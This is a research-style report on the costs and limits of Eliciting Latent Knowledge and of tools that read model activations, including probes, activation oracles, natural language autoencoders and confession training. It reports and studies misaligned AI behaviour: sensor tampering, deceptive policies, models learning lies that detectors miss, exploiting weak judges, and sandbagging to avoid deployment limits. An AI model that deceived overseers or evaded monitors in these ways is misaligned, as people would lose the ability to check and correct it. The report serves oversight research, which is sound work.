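But much of the difficulty lies in getting training to favour the honest reporter. In its prize announcement, the Alignment Research Center listed nine features that make ELK particularly hard, without mentioning the training budget. Two concern the computation that the reporters need, since honest translation may take far more than simulating a human. Others concern tampering that people cannot detect, either at the time or by anything they do afterwards.

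One feature on the list is that a predictor may predict what people will believe before it infers what is true. Christiano and colleagues describe a training method that rewards a reporter for answering early in the predictor's computation. They hoped this would favour honesty, because the predictor should infer that a thief has taken the diamond before it predicts whether people will ever find a clue.

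Their counterexample is a thief who corrupts the camera first and takes the diamond only if nobody could notice. Once the predictor has represented the corrupted camera, it is clear that people will believe the diamond is safe, but the thief may still turn back. A reporter that answers "safe" at that moment finishes sooner than an honest one, which has to wait until it is clear what the thief does. The developer could spend ten times as much on this method and still reward the wrong reporter, unless the extra spending also enabled people to recognize the corruption.

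The Alignment Research Center's contest did not produce a way around these problems. The center received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, but nobody won the $50,000 it had offered for the best ideas. This is only weak evidence about how hard ELK would be without a cost limit, because a winning entry also had to handle the counterexample about gradient descent and science.

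The lack of a known solution to ELK, even one that exceeds the cost limit, does not prove that the problem is fundamentally difficult. In 2021 Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution was possible. He and his colleagues were no longer sure that ELK contained any fundamental difficulty, rather than a series of technical difficulties with particular methods.

Still, the cost limit does not seem to be the main obstacle, because dropping it would not give developers a method known to work. It would let them try AI-assisted teaching on a much larger scale, with the problems Christiano expects. They could also choose an AI that predicts only what people would predict, but no known method would guarantee an honest reporter for an AI that knows more than people can learn.

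## How much computation would training and questioning a reporter take?

Nobody knows what a full ELK solution would cost, but simple arithmetic can identify the parts of the cost that would matter most. A developer would spend extra computation on training one or more reporters, and on questioning them about the policy's training episodes. As a share of the cost of training the policy, the addition is roughly:

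added cost = k(r + s·q·c)

- k is the number of reporters.
- r is the cost of training one reporter, as a share of the cost of training the policy.
- s is the share of episodes that the developer asks about.
- q is the number of questions per episode.
- c is the cost of answering one question, as a share of the cost of running an episode.

Nobody has measured these quantities for a reporter known to be honest, so the values in the table are illustrative. The 10% for training a reporter is the figure ARC's researchers hoped for.

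| Illustrative case | k | r | s | q | c | Training reporters | Asking questions | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap questions | 1 | 0.10 | 1 | 20 | 0.001 | 10% | 2% | 12% |
| Expensive questions | 1 | 0.10 | 1 | 20 | 0.05 | 10% | 100% | 110% |
| Expensive questions about 5% of episodes | 1 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 20 | 0.05 | 10% | 5% | 15% |
| Cheap questions to five reporters | 5 | 0.10 | 1 | 20 | 0.001 | 50% | 10% | 60% |

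Training the reporter accounts for most of the added computation when each question takes little computation to ask. When each question takes a lot, asking them uses ten times as much computation as the training, but if the developer asks about only one episode in twenty, training again uses more. Using five reporters multiplies both amounts by five, so it doesn't change which is larger.

The computation needed to answer a question depends on how much of the episode the reporter has to read. A reporter built as a second head reuses computation the policy has already done. Suppose an episode has 1,000 steps that each take the same amount of computation. If the reporter reads the policy's internal state at one step and does about one step's worth of work, the question takes about 0.001 of the episode's computation (c = 0.001). If it has to do the same at 50 steps, c is 0.05. With 20 questions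 about every episode, questioning takes more computation than training the reporter when c is above 0.005.

The formula assumes that all the training computation is spent on episodes. But a policy might begin as a model trained on text, with episodes taking only 40% of the total computation. Questions that doubled the computation for every episode would then increase the total by 40% instead of 100%.

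### When is it enough to question a sample?

Questioning 5% of episodes instead of all of them cuts the added computation in the table from 110% to 15%. Whether a developer can safely do this depends on how much harm one unchecked episode could cause.

In 2022 Christiano outlined a simple scheme in which the developer picks some of the AI's decisions at random and people judge them with the help of a supervisor AI. The supervisor could be another head on the same network as the policy, so that both learn from the same data. A person might ask the supervisor how switching on a machine will affect a room's temperature, then compare its answer with alternatives. If every action that the policy knows people would dislike has a low expected score, training should favour a policy that tries to act well.

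He saw two main ways this could fail. The judgements might not be good enough, for example because the policy implicitly understands some consequence of a plan that the supervisor doesn't report. This is the failure ELK is meant to prevent. Or the policy might behave well in training only so that it could pursue other goals later, and asking more questions about training episodes might not reveal this.

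Sampling can still discourage bad behaviour in the episodes that nobody checks. Suppose a harmful shortcut gains the policy one point, and the developer checks 5% of episodes. A penalty of more than 20 points makes the shortcut lose points on average. The developer has to make sure that the policy cannot predict which episodes people will check, for example by deciding whether to check each episode only after it ends.

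The sample also has to contain the behaviour. If a policy takes a harmful shortcut in 100 training episodes, checking a random 5% of all episodes has a 99.4% chance of catching at least one. If it takes the shortcut in only one episode, the chance is 5%.

Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. They care only about the AI's average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. For this to hold, AI systems must be unable to corrupt their training quickly or seize control from people. The AI may then do badly for a while when its circumstances change, but retraining corrects it before the losses add up to much.

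He also gives a mathematical version. Let ρ be the most that one decision can change the value of the outcome, d the number of decisions before the developer can retrain on the results, and T the total number of decisions. The goal is for the AI's total value to fall short of an aligned AI's by at most a constant multiple of ρd√T.

The AI's early mistakes matter less the longer it runs. For example, if ρ is 1, d is 10 and the constant is 1, the shortfall is at most 1,000 over 10,000 decisions, or 0.1 per decision, and at most 10,000 over a million decisions, or 0.01 per decision.

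Christiano argues that ordinary training could reach this goal if the developer could score decisions perfectly. The known proof of such a bound covers only convex losses, a simpler learning problem than training a neural network, but he expects something similar to hold for networks. Checking only a sample of episodes also lengthens the delay. If a fault appears in one episode in 1,000, a developer who checks every episode sees it after about 1,000 episodes on average, and one who checks 5% sees it after about 20,000.

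Developers need honest answers even when the stakes are low. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change happens in tiny steps over thousands of days. AI could still do enormous damage there if people understood none of the steps. A developer who samples decisions can ask fewer questions, but the answers have to be just as good.

If a single decision could be catastrophic, ρ is about as large as everything at stake, and the bound gives no useful guarantee. The developer then has to check every action before it takes effect, both during training and for as long as people use the system afterward. Checking adds 2% to the computation needed to run the finished system with the table's low-compute questions, and 100% with the high-compute ones.

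A developer might compromise by checking every action that looks irreversible and a sample of the rest. Suppose 1% of episodes contain such an action, and the developer also checks 5% of the others. That comes to about 6% of episodes, so even questions that take a lot of computation would add only about 16% to the total. But the developer needs a reliable way to recognise a dangerous action. The attack on the SmartVault's camera exploits a property of transistors that nobody knows about, so a person sorting actions by how risky they look could put it with the harmless ones.

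### Using a cheaper model to imitate the judgements

A developer can also question the reporter about only a sample of episodes, then train a model that takes little computation to run to imitate the resulting judgements. Researchers call this distillation. People turn the reporter's answers into scores, and a reward model, which is a model that scores a policy's behaviour during training, learns to predict them. The reward model then scores every episode.

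Suppose the developer questions the reporter about 5% of episodes at the table's higher rate, and the reward model adds 1% to the computation for every episode. Together these add 16%, plus the computation needed to train the reward model. Every episode gets a score, using about a seventh of the computation it would take to ask the reporter about all of them.

The reward model's scores are less trustworthy than the reporter's answers. If the reward model is given only the actions and camera footage, it may fail to distinguish a safe diamond from a convincing fake, which is the problem the reporter was meant to solve. It could also be given the policy's internal state, but then it might learn a shortcut that matches the reporter's verdicts on the sample but not elsewhere.

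Rare events make this more likely. If tampering occurs in five of 50,000 sampled episodes, a reward model that approves every episode matches the reporter on 99.99% of them. The developer can add staged attacks to the training data, but only attacks that someone has thought of. Training the policy then makes any mistake worse, because it reinforces whatever behaviour the reward model overrates.

These losses are easiest to accept when stakes are low, because the developer can keep questioning the reporter about fresh episodes and retrain the reward model when the two disagree. When stakes are high, the reward model could rank the options and the reporter could be used for the final check. If the SmartVault compares 100 plans, it could question the reporter about the highest-scoring plan and move on to the next only if the reporter finds a problem. If the first plan passes, this takes about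 one hundredth of the questioning needed to check all 100. It saves much less if most of the highest-scoring plans are tricks.

### Does an honest reporter stay cheap as the predictor grows?

The 10% hoped for in training depends on honest translation being much easier than prediction. ARC's own hard cases give reasons to doubt this.

Christiano and colleagues imagine a reporter trained to report how many people are in a room. If the predictor represents the world as rigid bodies, as people do, the reporter's job is fairly simple. It becomes harder if the predictor represents the world as molecules, and harder still with atoms or fields. They see no obvious upper limit on how complicated honest translation could become, though they note that the progression in this example must end because the physical world is finite. A human simulator only has to reproduce how people think, so it doesn't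 need to become more complex as the predictor does.

But an honest reporter can need far more computation than a human simulator and still need very little compared with the predictor. Christiano and colleagues consider a predictor with 10 trillion nodes, each representing a fact about the world, where almost any question may require looking at many nodes. Suppose the predictor does ten operations per node to make a forecast, or 100 trillion in all. Suppose also that an honest answer reads 1% of the nodes at one operation each, and that a human simulator always takes one billion operations. The honest answer then takes 100 billion operations, which is 100 times as many as the human simulator takes but only 0.1% of the predictor's total.

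The honest reporter then uses 100 times as much computation as the human simulator, though answering a question still takes only 0.1% of the computation needed for a forecast. The developer could easily provide that. But a training method that favours fast reporters would select the human simulator, so the developer might never get the honest reporter.

Christiano and colleagues suggest that an honest reporter could save computation by reusing what the predictor has already computed about what is happening, while a human simulator has to work out separately what a person would conclude. This advantage might grow as the predictor does. Their counterexample is that the human reasoning needed to answer the training questions may be fairly easy, in which case copying it would still take little computation.

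The reporter's complexity could be a bigger problem than its running time. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to three short rules. The predictor uses the rules to track every cell. The people in this world see only the number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block, and they think in terms of objects that move, flicker or collide.

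To answer honestly, the reporter has to store and check the pattern of cells that makes up each object, and an object with twice as many cells needs twice as much of both storage and checking. The rules people use to predict the object's behaviour grow more slowly as the object gets larger, so for large enough objects the honest reporter is both slower and more complex than the human simulator.

Yet the predictor's three rules stay the same length, and the list of patterns could be much longer than the rules. Each question still takes little computation, because checking one pattern takes less work than updating the whole grid once. A realistic predictor could not be this simple, because it would also have to represent the likely starting conditions, including a great deal about people. Still, Christiano and colleagues say the worst cases for ELK are those where matching the predictor's concepts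 to human ones is more complex than the predictor itself.

A more complex reporter has more to learn, which would probably raise r. Suppose training it takes 10% as much computation as training the predictor today. If the two amounts grow in proportion, the share stays at 10%. If the reporter's computation grows as the predictor's to the power of 1.5, the share reaches 100% when the predictor takes 100 times as much computation as today, and 1,000% when it takes 10,000 times as much. No measurement shows which kind of growth to expect. Christiano and colleagues suggest that methods would keep working at larger sizes on real AI because it is messy. As a caricature, they say that a method that stops working at a billion parameters for a single tidy model of the world might last until a trillion for a messy one.

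Finding the honest reporter could also take more computation than the reporter's size suggests. Christiano and colleagues consider penalising reporters that would give plausible answers when attached to many different predictors. A human simulator would do this because it needs little more than the predicted footage. To apply the penalty, the developer must search for another predictor that fits the same reporter. ARC suggests training this alternative alongside the real predictor instead of starting a new search at every step. An alternative as large as the real predictor and trained for as long would by itself add about 100% to the training computation, which would put r at about 1.1 in the illustrative cases. The penalty still fails in the worst case, because a bad reporter can memorise a simple predictor and give nonsense answers whenever it detects a different one.

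A developer could save computation by training a single model to do its task and answer questions. In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, Christiano describes an AI that makes money for its owner. If it buys a stock because it expects a merger, it should also tell the owner about the merger. Such a model needs little extra machinery because it uses the same knowledge for both jobs. But Christiano and colleagues worry that sharing parameters could favour the human simulator. They would work hard to prevent this, so a developer may have to give up some of the saving.

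### The cost of labels that are almost never wrong

The formula leaves out the cost of labelling the reporter's training data. The labels have to be extremely accurate, because consistent mistakes favour the human simulator.

The more labels the reporter needs, the more accurate they must be. If 10,000 are enough, Christiano and colleagues say the developer can tolerate any error rate well below one in 10,000. If it needs a billion, they suggest an error rate of about one in a billion. They think people might achieve this with enough care and paranoia, but that producing every label so carefully might cost too much.

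Suppose the policy costs $1 billion to train and the reporter needs a billion labels. At 10 cents each, ordinary labels would cost $100 million, or 10% of the policy's training cost. If labeling with extreme care raises the price to $10 each, the labels would cost $10 billion, or ten times the policy's training cost.

The developer may not need that much care for every label. If a few mistaken labels are enough for training to produce the human simulator, they must have an unusually large influence on the reporter. Christiano and colleagues suggest finding them by measuring how strongly each label affects the reporter's answers in situations where an honest reporter and a human simulator would disagree. The developer can then discard or recheck the most influential labels. In the example above, rechecking a million labels at $10 each would cost another $10 million, for a total of 11% instead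 of 1,000%.

This method depends on the mistakes being rare. If people make the same mistake in a large share of cases, no single label has much influence, and the mistake looks like an ordinary pattern in the data. The method also assumes that training on perfect labels would favour the honest reporter, which no known technique guarantees.

The developer can also score the reporter more forgivingly. In one procedure that Christiano and colleagues describe, a person compares the reporter's answer with an alternative, and training penalises the answer only if it is clearly worse. Training then doesn't penalise an honest answer just because the person would have worded it differently. An AI critic could also point out how the person might be mistaken, and the person could decline to judge. This makes the remaining labels more reliable, but the developer needs more cases. If people declined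 to judge nine cases in ten, a billion labels would require 10 billion cases.

Methods that learn from less data would lower all of these costs, as long as they didn't make training more likely to produce the human simulator. But Christiano and colleagues expect that the honest reporter may need a lot of data, because ELK is hardest when the reporter is complex compared with the predictor. Such a reporter would take more computation to train and need more labels, with a lower error rate.

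### Several reporters, and predictors that learn for themselves

ARC's emergency plan is to train many reporters and distrust any action that any of them flags. Christiano and colleagues would vary the training penalties, network designs and training algorithms, and train some reporters on especially cautious labels. They reason that a reporter that does well in training but fails later is probably doing something like human simulation, so a reporter that warns of tampering a person would have missed deserves more weight than the others. This reasoning fails if training rewards reporters for raising alarms or for disagreeing with the rest.

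The table's figure of 60% for five reporters assumes that each one takes as much computation to train as the first and answers every question. The developer accepts an action only if it passes all five reporters' checks, so questioning can stop early only when the action fails one. The reporters could share the computation that reads the policy's state, but they might then share any mistakes in that reading.

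A developer might also train a separate reporter for each question. Christiano and colleagues point out that a reporter that only has to locate diamonds needs to translate very few human concepts. Suppose training each of 20 such reporters takes 1% of the computation used to train the policy, and each reporter answers one question per episode that takes little computation. Training and questioning all 20 would then add 22% to the computation used to train the policy. If training each one took 10%, they would add 202%. Training only a few could still be useful, because the developer could require a more general reporter to agree with them.

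Predictors that train smaller models as they run would raise c, because the reporter may have to solve ELK again for each input.

Suppose the inner learning takes half of an episode's computation, and finding an honest inner reporter adds 10% to that half, or 5% to the episode's total. If the reporter repeats this work for each of 20 questions, it adds 100%, as with the table's computationally intensive questions. If it does the work once and answers each question with little further computation, the questions add only 7%.

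The calculation leaves out human effort. If the outer solution depends on people labelling answers, they can't label a new set for every inner model. Christiano and colleagues say the reporter would have to learn the relevant facts about people and use those instead of their labour, but nobody has shown how to do this.

Other predictors might plan, using an inner model of the world to decide which calculations to run. Some of those calculations might build up separate knowledge, so the reporter would have to look for latent knowledge in both the inner model and the calculations. Christiano and colleagues suggest having the predictor supply evidence that its inner reporter is honest, or helping people to learn the inner model directly, but these ideas are too rough to support an estimate of how much computation they would take. They think their practical methods would almost certainly fail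 on large models of this kind.

### ARC's four-step plan

ELK is only one step in ARC's rough plan for replacing Cakey, an imaginary AI baker that seizes power to get perfect ratings for its cakes. ARC wants to gain the knowledge Cakey would have acquired, without training an AI to seek high ratings for its cakes. People would then use this knowledge to train a safer AI.

| Step | What the developer does | Can the developer estimate the cost? |
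|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searches for instructions that would let a person with AI assistants bake cakes as good as Cakey's | No. Knowledge in a form people can use may cost more to find than knowledge built into an AI |
| 2 | Solves ELK, to match the concepts in those instructions with human ones | No. The hoped-for 10% has no measurement behind it |
| 3 | Writes a procedure by which a person with AI assistants scores predicted futures | No. ARC doesn't specify how many questions each score would take |
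| 4 | Trains a reward model on the scores, then uses it to train a new AI | Partly. These are ordinary kinds of training, but the number of scores needed is unknown |

The plan may require doing much of Cakey's training twice. Suppose training Cakey would take 100 units of computation. ARC hopes the search in step 1 can find the best instructions using about the same amount. Training the new AI in step 4 might then take up to another 100 units, for a total of up to 200 before any computation for a reporter. If the new AI could start from a model built in step 1, training it might take only 20 units, for a total of 120. The plan doesn't specify how much the two steps could share.

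ELK may not take up much of the plan's computation, although Christiano and colleagues believe it accounts for much of the difficulty. Under the table's assumptions, training one reporter would take 10 units, and asking it computationally demanding questions about 5% of episodes would take another 5. That total of 15 is less than the 20 units the new AI would need even in the more favourable case.

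## What have tools that read a model's knowledge cost in practice?

Researchers have built tools that do part of a reporter's job, and some need very little computation. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, can screen conversations for dangerous requests with about 1% more computation than running the model alone. Tools that answer open questions about a model's internal state take more computation, but training one can cost only a few hundred dollars.

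A low-cost tool helps with alignment only if its answers are honest. Researchers can score honesty only on questions whose answers they can find out, such as which secret word they chose. The studies therefore measure what it costs to read a model, but none shows that a tool's answers stay honest when people cannot check them.

### Probes

While a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or piece of a word). A probe is a small classifier that turns these activations into a score, such as the probability that a request is dangerous. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results. The developer fits the weights to labelled examples without changing the model. The model already produces the activations as it runs, so the only extra computation is the probe's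 arithmetic.

*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues) compares probes with other ways to detect requests for help with biological weapons. The tests used models from the Claude 3 Sonnet family and about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmless. The table gives each tool's computation as a share of the main model's.

| Tool | Added computation | How well it detected harmful prompts |
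|---|---|---|
| Linear probe with a moving average | 0.1% (illustrative) | Between separate classifiers that add 2% and 9% |
| Linear probe after an added question | 3% | About the same as the moving-average probe |
| Copy of the model's last layer, retrained | 4.25% (illustrative) | About as well as a separate classifier that adds 25% |
| Separate classifier | 25% | The best of the smaller separate models |

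Two of the compute estimates are illustrative because Anthropic doesn't disclose the details of its models' design. The probe with an added question comes closest to questioning a reporter. The developer appends a request to judge whether the text contains harmful biological information, then reads the activations at the end of the request. By these estimates, this probe takes 30 times as much computation as the moving-average probe because the main model must process the extra text.

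Anthropic later built probes into a full screening system. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the company's first system used separate classifiers, which added 23.7% to computation and raised refusals of harmless queries by 0.38%. In the new system, a probe screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a second stage that uses more computation. The whole system adds roughly 1% to computation and refuses 0.05% of harmless queries.

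In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first tried a more robust single classifier, which used 50% more compute than the original system. Screening in two stages, with newer models and a more efficient pipeline, cut that compute by a factor of 5.4. Adding probes cut it by about another factor of eight, for a total reduction of more than 40 times.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind found a similar saving with a different kind of misuse. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, they trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their chosen probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as having a language model judge each prompt. Its error rate was 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, on a measure that weights false alarms about ordinary traffic most heavily.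 Using the language model only where the probe was uncertain gave a lower error rate than using the language model alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the error bars were wide.

Making a probe reliable in unfamiliar conditions can cost much more than running it. A simple linear probe trained on short prompts missed 99% of the attacks in very long ones. Another kind of probe, trained on long prompts, missed about 1%, but training cost 22 times as much. Kramár and colleagues avoided most of that expense by redesigning the probe, which then missed 3% after training only on short prompts. They could find and measure the problem because they knew which long prompts contained attacks.

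All these probes detect misuse by the user, not dishonesty by the model. They show that a developer can cheaply read certain facts from activations during normal use, when people or other AI systems can label those facts.

### Do lie-detecting probes follow the truth?

Researchers have trained the same kind of classifier to detect lies, which takes equally little arithmetic. How well these classifiers, called deception probes, work depends heavily on how closely the test resembles the training examples. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, studied Google's Gemma 3 models, from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters. The probes score above 0.96 on clean benchmarks, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but they become fragile when conditions change.

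One reason is that lying coincides with other features in the training examples, so a probe can learn to detect one of those features instead. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight earlier linear probes on a model that plays a character with false beliefs, and attributes the differences between them mainly to their training data. For example, a probe trained on plain factual statements can perform poorly when the model is in conversation.

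*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) comes closest to testing for the difference between an honest reporter and a human simulator. Its main experiments use Llama-3.3-70B and a dataset that separates what is true from what the user expects to hear. Probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth also worked on the other four, but did poorly on lies that flatter the user's opinion and on cases that reverse the usual expectation.

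This doesn't prove that the probes had learned to predict what people believe, since they could have learned something else that usually accompanies truth. But a developer who had tested them only on the five ordinary kinds of truth would have had no warning of this failure. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) describes a related weakness in an earlier benchmark, where detectors that worked on one type of lie often failed on another. The failures were worst when a reader could not infer the lie from the transcript, which is when people would most need a reporter.

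### Models that answer questions about activations

A probe answers one fixed question. An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers any question about them in ordinary language, so it looks much more like the reporter ARC has in mind.

*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) trains a copy of a model to answer questions about the original's activations, using a small set of extra weights. The researchers record the original model's activations on some text and add them to placeholder positions in the copy's input, followed by a question. The copy learns from about a million examples. Some are questions about instructions the original model received, others are yes-or-no questions about a text, and the rest ask for the words just before or after the recorded passage. Training took 10 hours on one H100 chip for Qwen3-8B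 and the equivalent of 90 hours on one H200 for Llama-3.3-70B.

They then tested the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. One set of models gave hints about a secret word but never said it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading activations. On a model that followed hidden instructions, it was right 59% of the time, compared with 52%. On three of four tasks, the oracles matched or beat every alternative, including methods that only prompt the model.

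Using an oracle doesn't change the model it reads, so the model performs its task as well as before. The results show that an oracle can extract facts that don't appear in the text, even from models it wasn't trained on. But at 21% accuracy, an owner who relied on the oracle's answers would get the wrong word about four times in five.

Later work found reasons to distrust correct answers too. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and then answer from that text. It would be right whenever a careful reader would be right, which is how a human simulator behaves. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) finds that fine-tuned oracles also have blind spots for particular concepts that the activations contain. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that signs of uncertainty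 in an oracle's own activations may not show up in the confidence it states, so a developer cannot rely on an oracle to report its uncertainty.

*Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that makes answers read from a model's activations easier to inspect. An encoder reads the activations and, without seeing the question, picks 16 concepts for each token from a dictionary of 32,768. A decoder then answers the question using only those concepts, so people can look up the ones behind any answer.

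Researchers trained decoders for Llama-3.1-8B on between 18 million and 144 million tokens of web text, and used the version trained on 72 million because the concepts improved little after that. They then asked the decoder what the model had assumed about its user, such as gender. From 36 million tokens onward, the decoder did about as well as a similar tool without the bottleneck. It also detected when the model had used a secret hint but did not admit it when asked.

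In another case, the model refused a harmful request and cited the user's safety, while the decoder cited legal liability. The encoder had picked concepts related to liability, which supports the decoder's answer. But nobody has an independent record of why the model refused, and Huang and colleagues present such uses as speculative.

### Scoring a description by rebuilding the activation

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train a reader without labelled answers. One copy of a model describes an activation in words, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Training rewards descriptions that make the rebuilt activation more accurate. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* explains that the score is indirect because nobody knows what an activation encodes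 and so can't mark the description right or wrong.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B on questions with known answers, asking it to judge the age of a blog's author, the period of a book, or the native language of an essay's writer. For almost all of 32 ways of asking, the model was more accurate when it read descriptions of a few of its own activations than when it read the text. The activations held information that the model failed to report when asked, so this is a small example of eliciting latent knowledge.

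Such tests go out of date as models improve. Claude Opus 4.8, a far more capable model, did much better from the text alone, so these questions leave little hidden knowledge for a reader to find. To test a reader for that model, researchers would need harder questions whose answers they already know.

More training did not reliably make the readers more useful. Scores on every test improved over the first 100 of 500 rounds. After that, the descriptions became less accurate about a book's period and less likely to mention a plausible method for a maths problem, even as the rebuilt activations kept improving. A developer who trained for all 500 rounds would have spent five times as much as one who stopped at 100, and got a worse reader for those questions.

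The descriptions also contain many false claims. Bazzani and Mossing reduced them with 50 further rounds in which a judge rewarded claims it could verify and penalised claims it could refute. When they used the judge throughout training, the descriptions became vague. The judge also had to check claims against the text, so it could not correct claims about information held only in the model.

Researchers already use these descriptions to audit models before release. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, they found cases where the model appeared to be reasoning about a grader, though neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned one. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects to this kind of conclusion. Even if a description attributes to the model a belief that it is being tested, the activation might encode only that the prompt looks artificial. The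 existing checks would give the same results in either case, so passing them does not confirm the belief.

Compute is a bigger problem for these readers than for probes, because each description requires a language model to write several sentences. Describing every token in a 100,000-token transcript would take 100,000 descriptions. Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging the activations over a window of tokens before describing them. With 64-token windows, the same transcript would need about 1,560 descriptions. Averaging helped them find fabricated claims, whose traces run through a whole passage, until the window grew longer than the passage. But it made secret words harder to find, because their clearest trace appears at one point in the text.

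### Probes as a training reward

So far the tools have only read models whose training was over. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, come closest to questioning a reporter during training. They wanted Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google, to make fewer false claims in long answers, and they proceeded as follows:

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model, used web searches to label claims in Gemma's answers as supported or not. It also graded Gemma's attempts to correct or withdraw the false ones.
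2. The researchers trained probes on Gemma's activations to predict these labels and grades.
3. Whenever a probe flagged a claim during training, they asked Gemma to keep, correct or withdraw it.
4. Other probes scored the response, and training strengthened responses that scored well. Gemma's original version also checked that they were readable and on topic.

The scoring probes read activations from a frozen copy of the original model as it processed each response. Training could therefore change what Gemma wrote, but not how the copy represented a given response.

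The method scored 32,768 responses at each step, or about 9.8 million over the first 300 steps. Computing the rewards took 12.43 hours on 128 H200 chips. At $2.40 per chip-hour, that came to about $3,818, or 0.04 cents per response. Having Gemini check every response would have cost at least $344,064 in search fees, or 3.5 cents each, about 90 times as much.

This comparison leaves out the cost of the labels used to train the probes. Prasad and colleagues also trained Gemma directly on all the labelled corrections and withdrawals, and the length of that run implies about 176,000 examples. If each label took one search at the same price, the labels would have cost about $6,200, more than computing the rewards did. Labels and rewards together would still cost only about 1/34 as much as using Gemini throughout.

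The full system reduced false claims by 58%. Training alone accounts for 10 percentage points of this. The rest depends on also running the probes after training, choosing the best of 32 responses to each claim they flag, and inserting that response into the answer. A developer who wanted the full reduction would therefore pay to generate the extra responses whenever anyone used the model.

Gemma lost little of its general ability. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 69.2% to 67.2%. Its score on a test of graduate-level science rose by one point, and eight other scores moved by less than a point. The number of claims in each answer stayed at about 63, so the drop in errors did not come from making fewer claims.

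Reading the activations also worked better than asking Gemma to judge its own responses. Choosing among 256 responses to each flagged claim succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often with the probes than with Gemma's written scores. In an earlier version of the experiment, training on the written scores made Gemma produce more false claims. These results support the basic hope behind ELK.

But the probes learned to predict Gemini's verdicts, which Gemini reached by searching the web. Gemini also graded the final results, although the researchers checked more than 500 of its judgements by hand. The method shows how to make an expensive check cheaper, but not what the probes would report if no search could settle the question. Even on questions a search could settle, the probes caught only 56% of the false claims in the finished model's answers.

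### When does training with a lie detector produce honesty?

A model trained with a lie detector can score well either by no longer lying or by telling lies that the detector misses. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested which of these happens.

Researchers built a dataset of about 65,000 conversations, each with one honest reply and one deceptive reply. A reply counted as deceptive if it contradicted information in the prompt, so the researchers always knew which reply was deceptive. They trained a linear probe on 5% of the data, then used it to help simulated labellers choose between the two replies in each remaining conversation. The labellers tended to prefer a lie if the probe missed it, much as real people might prefer a pleasing answer they have no reason to doubt. The researchers then trained Llama-3.1-8B on these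 choices.

The trained model was more likely to be honest if the detector caught more than about 90% of lies, if training kept the model close to an honest starting point, or if the model learned from a fixed set of replies instead of exploring its own. With a weaker detector and more freedom to explore, the model deceived in over 85% of its replies, and the detector seldom caught it. When the model learned from fixed replies, it deceived in fewer than 25% of its replies for detectors of realistic accuracy.

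A more sensitive detector takes more work to use because it raises more false alarms. In one comparison, a probe caught about 68% of lies at a threshold that wrongly flagged one honest reply in 1,000, and about 91% at a threshold that wrongly flagged one in 100. If a careful labeller has to review every flagged reply, the second threshold gives them ten times as many honest replies to review. The computation hardly changes because the probe is the same.

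The dataset did not measure how useful replies were, so the experiment could not show whether honesty reduced task performance. Cundy and Gleave are also unsure that the results would hold for much more capable models. Probes tend to detect lies better in larger models, but a larger model may need fewer examples to learn which lies go undetected. A developer who cannot check the facts also cannot tell whether a detector catches 90% of lies or 50%.

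### Paying a model to report on itself

OpenAI has tried getting honest reports without reading activations. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model to write a second output, called a confession, after it finishes a task. The confession lists what the task required and whether the answer met each requirement. A judge model rewards the confession only for honesty, and the result doesn't affect the reward for the task, so a model that took a shortcut can admit it without losing reward.

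The argument for this is that telling the truth is usually the easiest way to earn the second reward. Suppose the judge would accept a false confession half the time and an honest one 90% of the time. Honesty then earns more on average, even though the judge is easy to fool. Admitting a specific fault also makes the judge's task easier, because checking one fault takes less work than searching a whole answer.

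Barak and colleagues tested this using a weak judge on a writing task with strict word counts. The judge was bad at counting words, and the model learned to exploit this in its answers, so the judge got worse at spotting failures in them. The same judge scored the model's confessions, yet their accuracy rose to nearly 100%.

In tests unlike the training tasks, training made the model more likely to admit bad behaviour and broken requirements. Training had little effect when there was nothing to confess. Results appeared to get worse on a test of deliberate underperformance. In most of those cases, the model admitted giving wrong answers but did not say that its aim was to avoid a threshold that would have stopped its deployment.

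The method needs no correct answers from people, so OpenAI could use it in all its reinforcement learning. The computation for confessions would then grow in proportion to the rest, though the post gives no figure for that proportion. If a model generates 10,000 tokens in an episode and then writes a 500-token confession, the confession adds 5%. The judge adds further computation, especially if it has to read the whole episode.

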